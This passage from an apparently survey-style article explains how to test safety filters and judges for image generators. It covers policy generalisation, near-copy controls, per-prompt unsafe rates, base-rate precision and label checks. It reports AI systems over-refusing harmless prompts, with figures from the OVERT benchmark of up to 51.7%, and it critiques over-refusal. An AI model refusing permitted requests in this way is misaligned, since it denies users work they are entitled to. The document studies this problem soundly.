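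They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers. The L1 column shows accuracy because L1 has no unsafe images, and the other columns show F1.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
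| Fine-tuning on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Fine-tuning on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

After fine-tuning on L1, the model called every image safe, which is unsurprising because "safe" was the correct answer to every L1 example. Fine-tuning on L5 slightly improved results on L3 and L4 but somewhat worsened them on L1 and L2. Piao and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot generalise across policies, but the L5 results don't support so strong a claim.

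Their own judge, SafeGuard-VL, first learns to describe unsafe content and is then trained with reinforcement learning to apply a written policy. On UnsafeBench, a set of unsafe images with a single policy, this training raised the model's F1 from 41.7 to 72.2. Its ability to adapt to different policies improved much less. On SafeEditBench, the untrained model scored 48.7 overall. Training only with reinforcement learning lowered the score to 45.6, and adding edited image pairs to the training raised it to 49.4.

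*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later also found that the version of SafeGuard-VL trained with reinforcement learning alone adapted poorly, using a benchmark that pairs each of 265 images with several policies. Its policy-shift score uses pairs of cases with the same image but different correct verdicts. A judge gets credit only if it gets both right, so one that ignores the policy scores zero. This version of SafeGuard-VL scored 4.0 out of 100, compared with 45.5 for GPT-5.4 and 50.6 for Gemini 3 Flash.

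Song and colleagues used decomposition to create the labels. Three vision-language models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it contained a real weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A program then applied each policy to the same facts. A safety judge could do the same. If a platform changed its rule about gambling, the judge could apply the new rule to its existing answers about the child and the machine. It would need to examine the picture again only if the new rule depended on another fact, such as whether the machine pays out money.

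They did not test such a judge. Their model, PolicyShiftGuard, reads the policy and gives a short verdict on the whole image. They trained it on pairs of policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image. The 7B version reached a policy-shift score of 72.1. Its accuracy was 86.3% on the kinds of policy used in training but 69.9% on new policies, on which people reached 90%.

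## How should an evaluator be tested before its scores are believed?

Suppose a company builds a filter to enforce its rule against pictures of children gambling, and the filter catches 95% of the harmful pictures in a test. This result is hard to interpret without knowing what else the test contained, who labelled the pictures and how common such pictures are in real use. The steps below are for testing such a filter, and most of them also apply to safety scores for image generators.

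### Separate refusals from failed drawings

Older generators avoided many harmful pictures only because they failed to draw what the prompt described, so a test should count these failures separately from refusals and from harmless versions of the scene.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT Image 2 avoided the harmful combination in 15.95% of cases when a text prompt asked for both concepts, 33.20% when it was given a picture of each concept and asked to merge them, and 69.89% when it was given a picture of one concept and asked to add the other. Editing had the highest rate, but only 41.19% of the edits showed both concepts, compared with 86.48% of the merged pictures and 87.75% of the pictures made from text. If the edits had shown both concepts as often as the pictures made from text, and the share of those edits that were harmful had stayed the same, the model would have avoided the harm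 in only about 36% of cases.

Some of the unsuccessful edits could be refusals, which would be real protection. But Qwen-Image, which the team ran locally, showed both concepts in almost the same share of edits (41.41%), so editing failures seem a more likely explanation than refusals.

Refusals can also change which prompts a score covers. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test for stereotypes in generated images, got no image from Nano Banana 2 for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2 produced no image for 44.0% of prompts about race but only 19.0% of prompts about professions, so its average bias score covers a different mix of prompts from GPT Image 2's. A fairer comparison would use only the prompts for which both models produced an image, and report the refusals alongside the scores.

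### Include harmless near-copies

To measure false alarms, the company needs harmless pictures that contain the same elements as the harmful ones, such as a child eating ice cream in an arcade while adults play the gambling machines. Landscapes would not help, because even a filter that flagged every child near a gambling machine would let them through. The matched stories of Leng and colleagues serve this purpose for picture stories.

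*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) gives an example of what easy cases can miss, although it tested chat models that read pictures, not image generators. With a blank picture attached to harmless text prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still refused only 2% of neutral instructions, but its refusals of prompts that merely sound harmful rose from 12% to 63%. Testing only the neutral instructions would have suggested that the blank picture made no difference.

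### Hold out whole combinations

If the company trains and tests its filter on different pictures of children in arcades, a good result may only mean that the filter has learned that combination. The test should therefore include combinations that are not in the training data.

The drop in recall on unfamiliar pairs, described earlier for the MultiHeaded filter, also occurred with PerspectiveVision, a second filter that Zhang and colleagues trained (from 84.87% to 69.89%). Recall alone makes MultiHeaded look better than it is, because its false alarms seem to have increased too. Its F1 scores imply that precision fell from about 68% on familiar pairs to 50% on unfamiliar ones. If the test images had the same mix as the benchmark's prompts, with two single-concept prompts for every combined one, the false-positive rate rose from about 22% to 34%. Flagging every image in that mix would have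 given a precision of only 33%, so the filter did learn something that carries over to unfamiliar pairs.

### Check the labels by hand and with a second judge

Every rate in the test depends on the labels being right. People should judge a random sample of the pictures without knowing the existing label or the filter's decision. The sample has to include pictures the filter allowed, because any harmful pictures it missed are among them. If 1% of the allowed pictures are harmful, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones, so the company should check a larger sample or concentrate on pictures that contain both a child and a machine.

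Three reviewers each went through about 20,000 images for TwoHamsters, but they first saw them as thumbnails sorted by concept, so the size of the check does not show that it was careful. Zhang and colleagues then used LlavaGuard to judge the harmful combinations, but they gave it the concepts in the picture, the harm and the targeted group, so any agreement from it is weak evidence. LlavaGuard is also one of the filters they later tested on the benchmark.

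A second judge should come from a different model family, as the work on alignment scores suggests. It should not be given any hint of the expected answer or be used to choose the test cases.

### Generate several images per prompt

A user who doesn't like a picture can ask for another, and a prompt that gives a harmless image with one seed may give an unsafe one with the next. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, therefore generated ten images for each prompt and reported two rates:

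*per-image unsafe rate = unsafe images ÷ all images*

*per-prompt unsafe rate = prompts with at least one unsafe image ÷ all prompts*

If each image independently has a 5% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe image is about 40% in a set of ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about 19% in a set of four. A per-prompt rate therefore means little without the number of images per prompt.

In practice, prompts differ greatly in how often they produce unsafe images. FLUX.1-dev had an unsafe rate of 24.74% per image and 53.97% per prompt on a set of prompts likely to produce unsafe images. If every prompt had carried the same risk, the per-prompt rate would have been about 94%. Instead, nearly half the prompts produced no unsafe images, and the rest produced 4.6 on average.

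For the same reason, we should expect a per-prompt rate of at most 40% when the average per-image rate is 5%. If one prompt in twenty always gave an unsafe image and the rest never did, the per-prompt rate would be only 5%.

The two rates can also move in opposite directions. SAeUron, a method that suppresses unwanted concepts inside the generator, lowered FLUX.1-dev's per-image rate to 21.02% but raised its per-prompt rate to 57.31%. The model produced fewer unsafe images, but they came from more prompts. That would be a small improvement for an app that makes one picture per request, but possibly worse for one that lets people try again. SafeDIG, the method Xue and colleagues propose, lowered both rates, to 11.51% and 38.01%.

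False alarms affect the per-prompt rate more than the per-image rate. Xue and colleagues count an image as unsafe if either Q16 or the nudity detector NudeNet flags it. If the two together wrongly flagged 1% of harmless images, and errors were independent from image to image, a generator that never made an unsafe image would still have a per-prompt rate of almost 10% at ten images per prompt. A developer can estimate this effect by running the same detectors on images generated from plainly harmless prompts, with ten images per prompt.

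### Convert the error rates to real traffic

About half of the cases in a typical safety test are harmful, whereas almost all real sessions are harmless. The session monitor of Leng and colleagues had a recall of 97.3% and a false-positive rate of 1.82%. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is harmful. In a million sessions, the monitor would then give these results:

| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
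|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 97 | 3 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 18,198 | 981,702 | 999,900 |

Only 97 of the 18,295 stopped sessions are harmful, a precision of about 0.5%. The monitor would stop about 187 harmless sessions for every harmful one it stops.

The false-positive rate is uncertain because it is based on 2 false alarms in 110 harmless series of prompts. The exact binomial method gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.22% to 6.41%, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with that result.

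| False-positive rate | Harmless sessions stopped per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% (low end) | about 2,200 | 4.2% |
| 1.82% (measured) | about 18,200 | 0.5% |
| 6.41% (high end) | about 64,100 | 0.15% |

The company can't tell from this test whether the monitor would stop 2,000 or 64,000 harmless sessions in a million. Even at the low end, about 24 of every 25 flags would be wrong. The uncertainty about recall matters much less, because the interval for 107 out of 110 is roughly 92% to 99%, which hardly changes the precision.

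The true uncertainty is probably larger because the 110 series are 55 stories in two languages, and a monitor that misclassifies a story in English may well misclassify it in Chinese. If both false alarms came from the same story, it might be fairer to count 1 in 55, which gives an interval from 0.05% to 9.7%. Precision could then be as low as about 17%, in which case most flags would still be wrong.

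A bigger problem with the 0.5% is that the harmless stories closely resemble hateful ones, while most real sessions don't. Suppose that 1% of harmless sessions are such near-copies, which the monitor stops at the measured rate, and that it stops only 0.01% of the others. It would then stop about 280 harmless sessions in a million, and about a quarter of its flags would be correct. These figures are invented, but they show why the company should measure false alarms separately for near-copies and ordinary sessions, and estimate how common near-copies are.

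For half of all flags to be correct, the overall false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, roughly the share of sessions that are harmful. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor is that accurate, the company would need to run it on about 30,000 typical harmless sessions without a false alarm. Until then, a flag might justify a slower second check, but hardly closing a user's account.

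### Look for wrongful refusals

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 4,600 harmless prompts that text-to-image systems are likely to refuse. One is a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the prompts, many adapted from a set for chatbots, and then filtered out any it labeled harmful. Cheng and colleagues kept those that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused. They also used Gemini to turn a sample of the harmless prompts into 1,785 harmful ones.

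The tested systems date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are out of date. The table gives averages over nine categories, such as privacy, copyright and violence.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL-E 3 through the developer interface | 18.5% | 57.2% |
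| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.898 between refusing harmless prompts and responding safely to harmful ones, but their table doesn't support calling this a fundamental trade-off. Through the developer interface, DALL-E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts and more harmful ones than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro, so a better filter can improve both rates. A filter can also do badly on both, as FLUX1.1 Pro did for illegal activities, where it refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts and only 58.4% of the harmful versions.

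The refusal rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because of how the prompts were chosen. Some labels are also wrong. People checked 100 prompts per category and agreed with more than 92% of the "harmless" labels in each. Up to 8% of the prompts in a category could therefore be harmful, and by refusing them a perfect filter would appear to have a false-positive rate of up to 8%.

Label errors of this size matter when newer methods report low rates of wrongful refusal. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) describes a guard for Stable Diffusion 1.4 that refused 5.27% of 1,600 OVERT prompts labeled harmless, the lowest rate of seven methods. Some of those prompts could have been mislabeled and correctly refused. The guard had also been adapted on 200 other OVERT prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how it would treat harmless prompts of a different kind.

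OVERT can't replace near-copies in a test for split requests, because its harmless prompts sound dangerous and the parts of a split request don't. A filter could accept every prompt in OVERT and still refuse every picture of a child in an arcade.

### Ask questions about harmless pictures

A system can also fail a harmless request without refusing it, so counting only refusals can make a method look more successful than it is. Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce wrongful refusals by having a language model rephrase the harmless prompts. For the illegal-activities category, Imagen 3's refusal rate fell from 48.0% to 2.0%, but only 44.0% of the rephrased prompts kept their original meaning.

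TIFA can detect such losses if its questions come from the user's original prompt. Yousaf and colleagues gave the same harmless prompts to the original model and each safety-trained version, then compared their shares of correct answers. The questions cover details such as a yellow beak or the number and colour of vases. In their examples, the safety-trained model got these details wrong, yet CLIPScore gave its images higher scores than the correct ones. A developer should also compare results by category, because an average can hide a larger loss on one kind of prompt, as it did for DES on food.

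This comparison is more reliable than a single TIFA score because it uses the same questions and VQA model for both sets of images. The bias towards "yes" still shrinks the differences, so the damage from safety training may be somewhat larger than the TIFA scores suggest.

All 12 earlier safety methods that Yousaf and colleagues reviewed measured usefulness with FID, CLIPScore or both. One of them, STEREO, even measured it on a collection of unsafe prompts.

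Some newer work still relies on the same measures. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds a control step to existing safeguards that act during image generation. Combined with one of them, SAFREE, it cut the success rate of prompts designed to provoke nudity from 79.7% to 2.5% on one benchmark. Its main comparison on harmless prompts uses only FID, which improved from 25.04 to 20.95, and a CLIP score, which fell from 31.38 to 30.36. DES also improved FID and lowered the CLIP score, yet TIFA revealed a clear loss. The new method may do better than DES, but a developer would have to run TIFA or a similar test to find out.
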